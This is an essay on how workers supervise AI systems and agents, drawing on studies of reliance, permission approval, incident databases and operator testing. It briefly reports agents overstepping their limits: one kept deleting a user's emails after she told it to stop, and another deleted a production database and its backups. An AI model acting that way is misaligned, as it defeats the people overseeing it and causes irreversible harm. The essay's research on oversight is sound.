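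Sometimes an operator's order to stop has no effect on an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

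Other workers never had the authority. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States about the AI systems they used at work. For the six in healthcare, AI was an *assistant* that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, while they made the decisions and were responsible for them.

For the five finance workers, AI was an *arbiter*. Software approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain the result. One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Another couldn't explain to two customers, friends in very similar situations, why the system had approved one and refused the other. Two branch managers described refusals that didn't account for the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, but they had few ways to add this information or change the outcome.

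For the five in management, the AI did the managing, either by assigning work or by making recommendations that staff were expected to follow. A recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, any other choice "feels like the decision that needs defending". Officially, that system only gives advice, but in practice it comes close to automatic mode.

Lee and colleagues also met skeptics who resisted. A crew member at a multinational chain said that after an inspector nagged them, staff followed the scheduling system for a while, then went back to doing what they preferred. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. So when a system in automatic mode depends on people to carry out its plan, a skeptic can disrupt the work even without an off switch.

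Lee and colleagues call the gap between what workers are held responsible for and what they can decide *accountability-authority asymmetry*. Sixteen interviews are enough to show that this gap occurs, but not how common it is or whether it leads to more mistakes. Each role also came from a different field, so some of the differences between arbiters and assistants may reflect differences between banking and medicine.

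### Why is supervising harder than deciding?

The EU's AI Act requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI, but supervisors can't use their authority to stop an error they don't notice. To stop a wrong action, a supervisor has to notice it, understand it, have the power to intervene and do so in time. If each of these four conditions has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are met, the supervisor stops only 41% of errors.

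Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automation makes the supervising worker's job harder. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, where a computer controls the process and a person watches in case it fails. Earlier laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

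Operators also lose the skill they need to take over. A practised operator brings a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who used to run the plant well may be out of practice after years of only monitoring it. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

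Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but a supervisor in an emergency may have to act at once. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

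Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking a person to check the work of a control system that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. The computer may process more factors, and process them faster, than anyone can follow, so at best the supervisor can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* reports no experiment of its own, but later research supports much of its argument. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), people who monitor a system detect failures later, need time to work out what state it is in, and pay less attention as it becomes more reliable.

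AI agents can leave a supervisor even less time to intervene than an industrial plant does. In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

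People can miss an error even when they have more time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a hidden defect but passed them. Although the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

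A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results make Bainbridge's point about lost practice more worrying, because people who delegate their programming may lose the skill that helps them catch the agent's mistakes. The evidence that this is happening is still thin. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents feared losing their understanding of the code, but their answers don't show whether they had lost any.

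Better automation can be safer overall even when the supervisor's attention fades. Suppose a new version of a system makes a tenth as many errors, and its supervisor, who used to miss 60% of them, now misses 95%. About a sixth as many errors get through as before, but the company can hardly count on the supervisor to catch the errors the system still makes.

### How closely do people watch AI agents?

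Most of the data on supervising agents come from software developers, who were among the first to use them widely. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. The developer can have it ask permission before each action, which is advisory mode on a small scale, or let it act without asking.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But if one in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who answers 100 a day would see a dangerous one about once every ten working days, and people are bad at watching for events that rare.

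Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was defending a decision to let an automated check replace most permission requests, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been hastier to begin with. Even so, real developers could reject dangerous commands at three times this rate and still approve most of them.

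Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Participants who had to approve each of the agent's 18 actions approved about 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task.

People describe themselves as somewhat more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

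People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this interpretation.

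A less reassuring explanation is that some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since someone who approves each step can refuse the next one and has little need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of the errors that matter, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues they did not.

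### Do the three user types still fit?

An experienced Claude Code user may seem like both a delegator, because the agent works without asking, and an interactor, because the user keeps interrupting it. Users also respond differently depending on what the agent asks, rejecting only 3% of its requests to take an action but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found the same inconsistency within individuals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Many developers who are interactors when they review an agent's code are therefore delegators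 when they approve its actions.

Supervising an agent involves several decisions that Saberi's types combine into one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results afterwards. A developer who never watches an agent may still have set limits by confining it to a copy of the files, where it can do no harm.

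Developers differ in how much they generally delegate. Wu and colleagues asked them to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. This is some evidence that certain developers are inclined to delegate more whatever the activity, particularly since those who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. But some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would exaggerate the differences between developers. The remaining 70% or so of the variance includes cases where a developer trusts the agent with one activity but not another.

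Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The surveys and usage data cover people who already use agents, so skeptics are largely missing. A developer who distrusts agents may write the code without one. None of these studies shows how well people supervise an agent that they distrust but their employer requires them to use.

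## When does the mismatch come from the system's design?

Saberi takes the AI system as given and asks which workers suit it. But a system can be built so that hardly anyone could use it safely. When American regulators investigated crashes of partly self-driving cars, they found many in which the automation had handed control back less than a second before impact. A driver waiting for that handover had no time to act on it, whatever their decision style.

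Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes these crashes and also a system that worked as intended but did not suit the people it affected. To save money, Starbucks used a scheduling program that assigned shifts according to how many customers it expected. The program gave employees constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied dramatically. Hoffmann calls this *integration harm*, harm that a working system causes because it doesn't fit its surroundings.

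If design faults like these cause most accidents, an employer who trains or reassigns workers is not fixing the main cause. Two related studies from 2026 provide some evidence about how common these faults are.

### Do developers and workers want the same system?

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed 202 American workers and 197 developers about 171 job tasks. The workers rated tasks they knew well from their own jobs, and the developers rated tasks from the same list. For each task, respondents rated the ideal AI system on 12 five-point scales, each running between two opposite traits.

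To cover more of the economy, Ranjit and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, answer as a worker or a developer would for 10,131 tasks in 19 sectors. The last column of the table gives the number of sectors in which these simulated workers and developers disagreed by at least half a point and by more than chance would explain.

| Trait pair | Meaning | Sectors with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|
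| Straightforward or polite | Sincere, or polite even if not fully honest | 16 |
| Explainable or fast | Decisions people can understand, or automatic ones without explanation | 16 |
| Flexible or determined | Willing to change course, or persistent | 9 |
| Complex or routine | Handles complex work, or routine work | 8 |
| Tolerant or strict | Open-minded, or follows rules exactly | 5 |
| Empathetic or apathetic | Addresses needs and emotions, or just handles data | 4 |
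| Open or definitive | Open to challenge, or treats decisions as final | 3 |
| Practical or imaginative | Follows familiar approaches, or brings new ideas | 2 |
| Precise or basic | Highly skilled, or fast and simple even if less perfect | 2 |
| Warm or business-like | Shows care, or stays neutral | 1 |
| Personal or general | Adjusts to the individual, or treats everyone the same | 0 |
| Insightful or simple | Shows deep understanding, or keeps things simple | 0 |

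Workers and developers disagreed most about politeness. Workers wanted straightforward systems, while developers wanted polite ones, and the average gap was 1.6 points in the 16 sectors. Ranjit and colleagues give the example of a production engineer who asks about a fault and wants a short checklist, but gets long, polite paragraphs full of speculation. Workers also preferred tolerant systems, while developers preferred strict ones, particularly in education and social services, where staff often have to make exceptions, such as accepting late coursework.

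The answers from real people showed almost the same gap on politeness, but they differed from the simulated answers on some other pairs, including "precise or basic", which matters most for the second study. Ranjit and colleagues recruited developers who had technical jobs and used AI at least weekly, but who did not necessarily build software for the jobs they rated. Some of the gap may come from asking developers about work they had never done, although people who design real products can also lack experience of the work they design for.

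### Do these differences cause accidents?

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used the same survey to explain harm that had already happened. They began with all 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. They then used GPT-5, a language model, to identify from the reports 286 incidents that had happened at work.

The model then compared each of these incidents with the 171 job tasks. It kept a task only if the use of AI for that task was the main source of the incident. This left 214 incidents with 482 *task occurrences*, since one incident can involve several tasks.

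For each trait in each task occurrence, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used the model to judge whether the AI showed the trait when the worker needed the opposite one, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had not shown it. They counted a mismatch when the first answer was yes, the second was no, and the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait for that task.

By this test, mismatch caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%, and was present in 378 of the 482 task occurrences. In 58.8% of the mismatched task occurrences, the AI was basic when workers wanted it to be precise. In 26.9% it was simple when they wanted it to be insightful, and in 24.1% it was general when they wanted it to be more personal. These shares overlap because one task occurrence can have several mismatches.

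The typical mismatch varied by profession. In law, where mismatch accounted for 97% of incidents, systems were typically imaginative where lawyers wanted them to be practical. For example, a South African legal team used Legal Genius, a tool supposedly trained on the country's own precedents, and it produced fictitious cases for an urgent court filing. In human resources, systems were fast and definitive where staff wanted them explainable and open to challenge. Each of these two mismatches appeared in 70% of the incidents that involved analysing employment data. Across all professions, mismatches involving fast systems became less common over the years, while those involving imaginative systems increased after 2022 as generative AI spread.

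The traits that workers and developers disagreed about most were not the ones that caused most incidents. Excessive politeness contributed to only 0.4% of the mismatched task occurrences. Two of the three most frequent problems, simple systems and general systems, involve traits on which Ranjit and colleagues found no clear gap in any sector. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues caution that an overly agreeable system may cause harm slowly, or in ways that don't make the news. Even so, surveying what developers and workers want seems to be a poor way to predict what will go wrong.

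### How Amazon dismissed its delivery drivers

One human resources case is Amazon Flex, whose contract drivers deliver packages in their own cars. According to Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), algorithms rated the drivers mainly on punctuality and decided who got more routes and who lost access to the app.

Stephen Normandin had delivered packages in Phoenix for almost four years and had excellent ratings. Then Amazon sent him to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates and offices were still locked. On another delivery, a parcel locker would not open. He spent 30 minutes on the phone with support and had to take the packages back. His rating then fell sharply and took six weeks to recover. In October 2020 he learned by email that his standing had fallen too low and that Amazon was terminating him.

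Neddra Lira, a driver in Texas, received an email on 1 October that called her one of Amazon's best delivery partners. The next day another email dismissed her for violating the terms of service, and she never found out how she had violated them. She and Normandin both appealed, and their final rejections arrived on the same day, signed with the same name.

The system's data on such drivers may have been quite accurate, because packages had arrived late or come back undelivered. But the data did not include the reason, so a reviewer who saw only a low rating could not tell a careless driver from one who had been stuck at a locked gate. Flex is therefore better evidence about accurate systems than an invented court case is.

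Accounts differ on how much say human managers had in dismissals. According to The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Amazon said that managers review the drivers the system flags and that no algorithm makes the final decision to dismiss, which would mean the system worked in advisory mode. Bloomberg's sources said that managers reviewed cases hastily or not at all because they had to meet their own performance standards. A former employee of one support centre said that dozens of part-time seasonal workers with little training handled problems for millions of drivers. Amazon called the complaints anecdotal and said it investigates every appeal. Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, but this sample is too small to show how common such mistakes were.

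De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treat Amazon Flex as a case of developers putting speed first. They quote an engineer saying that the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage", but in Bloomberg's article a former engineer was describing how people inside Amazon saw the programme. The same engineer said that executives had expected it to go badly and only asked how badly. Other former employees said the engineers had worked hard to make the system fair and to allow for traffic jams and locked buildings.

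Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had decided it was cheaper to trust the algorithms than to pay people to investigate mistaken dismissals, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. If the managers are right, the most important decision was one about money and staffing that the developers did not make.

### Is "too basic" another word for wrong?

The 83.6% figure leaves out the workplace incidents that matched none of the surveyed tasks. The paper reports 66 of these, but subtracting the 214 incidents the figure covers from the total of 286 leaves 72. The 179 mismatched incidents are 63% of all 286. If all 72 excluded incidents were also mismatches, the share would be 88%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 88%, even if the model classified every case correctly.

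A bigger problem is that de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues kept only tasks for which the use of AI was the main source of the incident, and excluded those for which it was only a partial source. The accident in John's mine would probably have been excluded, because the alert was correct and he ignored it. A study that selects incidents mainly caused by AI cannot show that AI systems cause more incidents than the people who use them.

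The test for a mismatch is also easy to meet, because a mismatch on any one of 12 pairs of traits is enough. Incidents with at least one mismatch had 3.7 on average. The most common one, basic instead of precise, fits almost any mistake. The survey describes a basic system as "fast and simple even if less perfect" and a precise one as "highly skilled". Few workers would choose a basic system for important work, and most errors would not have happened if the AI had been more skilled. So the 58.8% may largely reflect AI mistakes.

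The same is true of the invented court cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) treats such inventions, known as hallucinations, as a failure of the technology. That description fits better than coding them as too imaginative, which suggests that the tool's style didn't suit legal work. Even a lawyer who wants imaginative arguments needs real precedents, so the output would be wrong for any user.

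The preferences also came from people who were not involved in the incidents. The language model used news reports to infer what the South African lawyers needed, but nobody asked them what kind of tool they had wanted. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues then compared the model's inference with how surveyed workers had rated the task in general. Two researchers checked the model's trait judgments for 100 incidents and mostly agreed with them. But they were reviewing the model's existing answers, which makes agreement more likely, and they worked from the same news stories.

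Journalists can frame the same events in different ways. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) compares reports about an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women. Some blamed sexist data, while another wrongly presented this kind of algorithm as better than human judgment. Ledford also searched the AI Incident Database by hand for incidents in which AI affected workers, and found 57 among 721 (8%). De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classified 23% of incidents as having happened at work. They used a broader definition and a later version of the database, but the difference shows that the share depends heavily on what counts as a workplace incident.

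### Who is responsible?

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers wanted a trait that the workers did not. They report this for 73.6% of mismatched task occurrences, although their counts (293 of 378) give 77.5%.

Neither figure says much about fault, because a disagreement on just one trait is enough. Suppose that developers and workers had only a 10% chance of disagreeing on each pair, independently of the others. They would still disagree on at least one of the 12 pairs for

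1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

of tasks. The threshold for a disagreement was also low, at half a point. In the survey by Ranjit and colleagues, the ratings that different developers gave the same task typically differed by about 1.3 points.

The developers in the survey had not built the systems in the incidents either, so their answers show at most that other developers might have made similar choices. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues accept that developers often follow their employers' priorities. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to hand to AI before workers have any say.

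Li and colleagues counted differently and got a very different answer. They read 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most were associated with how people had used the system. Many of these involved malicious use, which has little to do with a worker who trusts bad advice. But their result shows that the share of blame depends heavily on which incidents researchers include and which causes they look for.

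The question that de Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked about the AI also applies to the worker. The South African incident probably would not have happened if the lawyers had looked up every case before filing, so researchers who considered only the worker would have blamed the users. The answers about the AI and the worker can both be right, because an accident usually has several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. The shares attributed to developers, employers and workers can therefore add up to far more than 100%.

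### What about accurate systems?

Most of this evidence is about systems that made mistakes. If every "basic" verdict means that the output was inaccurate, the system could have been accurate in at most 41% of the mismatched task occurrences, and the invented citations reduce that share further. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database, Hoffmann linked 89 to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI, more than to any other cause. Although that sample also includes incidents outside work and deliberate abuse, the result suggests that a company worried about AI accidents should first make sure that the system performs its task correctly.

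Individual cases show better than these totals how an accurate system can lead to harm. Flex and the Starbucks scheduler show that a system can measure or predict well and still leave out what matters to the people affected. The telecommunications bot that nobody could stop is a weaker example, because it also made many wrong decisions.

Sometimes the rules around a system make workers follow it. NarxCare, a tool for American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse. The supplier says the score should inform decisions, not determine them. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors, afraid of losing their licences, rely heavily on the scores and have cut prescriptions even for patients who need them. A skeptic in the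 same job could also lose a licence, so these doctors may not be delegators.

An employer who sees a bad decision therefore has to ask what the worker could have done differently. The lawyers who received invented cases could have looked them up, so both their habits and the tool need fixing. But a hurried Flex reviewer with no record of the locked gate had little chance of doing better, and neither did the lone analyst at Capita. The Flex reviewer needed Amazon to provide the missing information and enough time to read it.

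## How can an organisation detect a mismatch before deployment?

Before it switches a system on, an employer can learn a good deal about what its workers will do with it by giving them cases whose right answers it already knows. A decision-style questionnaire can't replace such a test, because it hardly predicts who will accept wrong advice. The test has five steps:

1. List the decisions that operators will make with the system, and what each kind of error would cost.
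2. Collect cases with known answers, including enough cases where the AI is wrong.
3. Have the future operators judge each case alone, then show them the AI's output and let them change their answer.
4. Calculate each operator's good-switch rate and bad-switch rate.
5. Work out how often each error would happen on the job, and enter the results in a *risk matrix*, a table that sets the likelihood of each error against its severity.

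### Setting up the test

The known answers have to come from cases whose outcomes are now clear or that experts have already judged. An insurer, for example, can use emails it has since confirmed as scams or genuine. The AI's errors should be real ones, because operators may find invented errors easier or harder to spot.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI that classified 86% of reviews correctly. They selected the reviews so that each participant saw eight right and eight wrong verdicts from the AI.

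An organisation should test the system with the people who will use it. Researchers seldom do this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), and seven only simulated the AI. A company therefore can't assume that published rates apply to its own staff.

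The test should also match working conditions, so analysts who will have one minute per alert at work should have one minute in the test. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 crowd workers the hotel-review task under different kinds of pressure. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Those who saw a written explanation with the AI's verdict then became worse both at adopting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. Participants also rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review under the time limit, compared with 30 without it. In another condition, losing 80 cents for each mistake did not reliably make participants more discerning.

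Asking for an answer before showing the AI's output is a problem when workers see the output first on the job, as Jess does. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrests, people who saw the AI's prediction at once were about as accurate as people who made their own prediction first. A company can't assume that this holds for its own task. It could test some cases by showing the AI's output at the point when operators will see it at work, and compare the results with those of similar cases judged without the AI.

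John's evacuation alarm needs a simpler test, because he may have no opinion about a danger until the alarm sounds. The mine could simulate shifts with genuine and false alarms and count how often he evacuates for each.

### How do the published measures correspond to the switch rates?

Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which many later experiments have used. The first is the good-switch rate and the second is one minus the bad-switch rate, so neither counts cases in which the operator and the AI agreed from the start. An older way of counting looks only at the AI's advice and the final answer. Raees and Papangelis compare how the two approaches treat the eight possible outcomes:

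| Operator at first | AI | Final answer | Older count | Switch rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Good switch missed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Good switch |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Bad switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Right answer kept |
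| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The top row shows the main difference. If Jess would have believed a scam anyway, the older count includes the case as reliance on the filter, although the filter did not change her mind. The company should still record these cases, because a scam got through in each one.

Anyone comparing products should also check the denominator of any published percentage. Raees and Papangelis give a formula for overreliance that divides the number of bad switches by the number of all initial disagreements. In the earlier example, the AI is 95% accurate and the operator 80%, so in 200 ordinary cases there are on average 38 in which only the AI is right and eight in which only the operator is. An operator who makes four bad switches has a bad-switch rate of 50% (4 of 8), but an overreliance of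 only 9% (4 of 46) by this formula.

### Why do agreement rates and surveys mislead?

A company can easily count how often its staff agree with an AI system, since the software records it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two such measures, neither of which accounts for who was right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the operator changes to the AI's answer.

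Suppose that two operators, Ann and Ben, judge the same 200 cases.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI was right (38 cases) | 23 | 15 |
| Switches when only the operator was right (8 cases) | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Good-switch rate | 61% | 39% |
| Bad-switch rate | 0% | 100% |
| Correct final decisions | 91.5% | 83.5% |

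Ann and Ben have the same agreement and switch fractions, although he accepts every piece of bad advice and she accepts none. A high agreement fraction also does not show that someone listens to the AI, because a skeptic who never changed an answer would still agree with it in 77% of these cases.

Measuring only one of the switch rates can also mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples adopted right advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But the people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. A company that measured only the good-switch rate would have considered the examples an improvement.

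In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. The score rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They did not get better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them.

Surveys are an even weaker guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how much they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. That is a moderate relationship, and agreement is a poor measure of errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

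People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Questionnaires about character are no more reliable. When Haduong and Smith measured participants' attitude to risk with two established tests, one classed 65% as risk-loving and the other classed 70% of the same people as risk-averse.

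### Measuring the loss in money or harm

The switch rates treat every case as equally important. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead measure performance in *payoffs*, which can stand for money, injuries or whatever else the organisation cares about. They compare the operator's actual score, *B*, with three others:

- *R*₀, the score of the operator alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher
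- *R*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible choice between the two answers in each case
- *R*ₘ, the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI as often as the operator does.

The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that working together could add, and Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

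*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If each correct decision is worth one point, the AI alone scores 190 in Ann and Ben's test, and a perfect chooser scores 198. Ann and Ben each sided with the AI in 23 of their 46 disagreements with it. Someone who sided with it in the best 23 cases would score 183, so both have a reliance loss of (198 − 183)/8, or 1.9. Ann scored 183 and has no discrimination loss, while Ben scored 167 and has a discrimination loss of (183 − 167)/8, or 2. Ann would do better just by accepting the AI's answer more often, but Ben also has to learn to recognise its mistakes.

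Guo and colleagues used these measures to re-examine an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have changed very little.

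The method needs more data and more assumptions than the switch rates. The ideal decision-maker in the example always knows who is right, which no real person could do. Guo and colleagues calculate a more modest ideal by grouping similar cases, but a company with a few hundred cases may not have enough in each group. The company also has to decide how many lost emails are as bad as one successful scam, though it needs a rough answer for the risk matrix anyway.

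### How many cases does the test need?

Two hundred cases sound like a lot, but the bad-switch rate depends only on the eight or so in which the operator was right and the AI wrong. If an operator switches in *k* of *n* relevant cases and *p* = *k*/*n*, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

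If an operator makes a bad switch in four of eight cases, the interval for their rate of bad switches is 22% to 78%, so they could be fairly good at resisting wrong advice or very poor at it. With 20 bad switches in 40 cases, the interval is 35% to 65%, which is still wide but more useful.

About 1,000 ordinary cases would contain 40 in which only the operator was right. The organisation can reach that number with fewer cases by selecting them according to whether the AI's advice is right. If the operator is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is, 50 cases with wrong advice will contain about 40 in which only the operator is right, and these count towards the bad-switch rate. Another 200 cases with right advice will contain about 40 in which only the AI is right, and these count towards the good-switch rate. At two minutes each, the 250 cases take a little over eight hours.

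The operator's raw score in such a test understates their accuracy at work, because the AI is wrong four times as often as usual. The company should put the switch rates back into the everyday proportions. An operator with a good-switch rate of 60% and a bad-switch rate of 50% would get about 82% of the test cases right, but at work would get

76% + 19% × 0.6 + 4% × 0.5 = 89.4%.

A company doesn't always need to measure the bad-switch rate precisely. With these proportions, an operator whose rate is 78% makes only about two more mistakes per 100 decisions than one whose rate is 22%. The 200 ordinary cases may be enough if a mistake means a lost invoice, but not if it could kill a patient.

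Small tests can still identify extreme cases. An operator who accepts wrong advice in all eight relevant cases has an interval from 68% to 100%, so the company has good reason to worry. But it should not rank its staff on so few cases. If 20 operators each had a true bad-switch rate of 50%, there would be about an even chance that at least one would switch in seven or more of the eight cases. To reliably tell an operator with a rate of 40% from one with a rate of 60%, the company would need about 95 relevant cases from each.

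Published experiments have the same limitation. People are right only about 55% of the time in the hotel-review task, so the eight wrong verdicts in the test by Schemmer and colleagues give about four relevant cases per participant. That is enough to compare two groups of 100 people, but far too few to assess an individual.

### What if the test itself changes how people behave?

Filling a test with AI errors can make operators more careful than they would be at work. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, according to Harvard's account, recruiters assessed job applications with either a good AI or a deliberately poor one. Those with the poor AI stayed vigilant, spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with the good AI worked faster and delegated more.

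An operator who notices that a fifth of the advice is wrong may therefore reject bad advice that they would accept from a system that is 95% accurate. The measured bad-switch rate would then be too low, which is more dangerous than if it were too high. The operator may also reject more good advice, which would make the measured good-switch rate too low.

Neither Schemmer and colleagues nor Haduong and Smith told participants how accurate the AI was or gave them any feedback after the two practice cases. This makes it harder for participants to work out the AI's error rate, but an operator who knows the job well will still notice many of the errors. The planted errors are most likely to distort these operators' results.

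A company can instead plant very few errors and test many people. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked this way and showed fairly precisely how often the group rejected such commands, but one planted command per session reveals almost nothing about an individual tester. A company with 20 operators might run both kinds of test and treat a much lower bad-switch rate in the error-filled test as a warning. It could also plant an occasional error in ordinary work over several months, as long as somebody stops the resulting decision before it does harm.

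Testing before deployment also misses what operators learn from the system afterwards. John might have passed a test on his first day and become a skeptic later. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments measure reliance once and few follow how it changes. Repeating the test after several months would show whether operators' reliance has changed, and simulating a series of mostly false alarms before deployment could show how quickly it is likely to change.

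### Entering the results in a risk matrix

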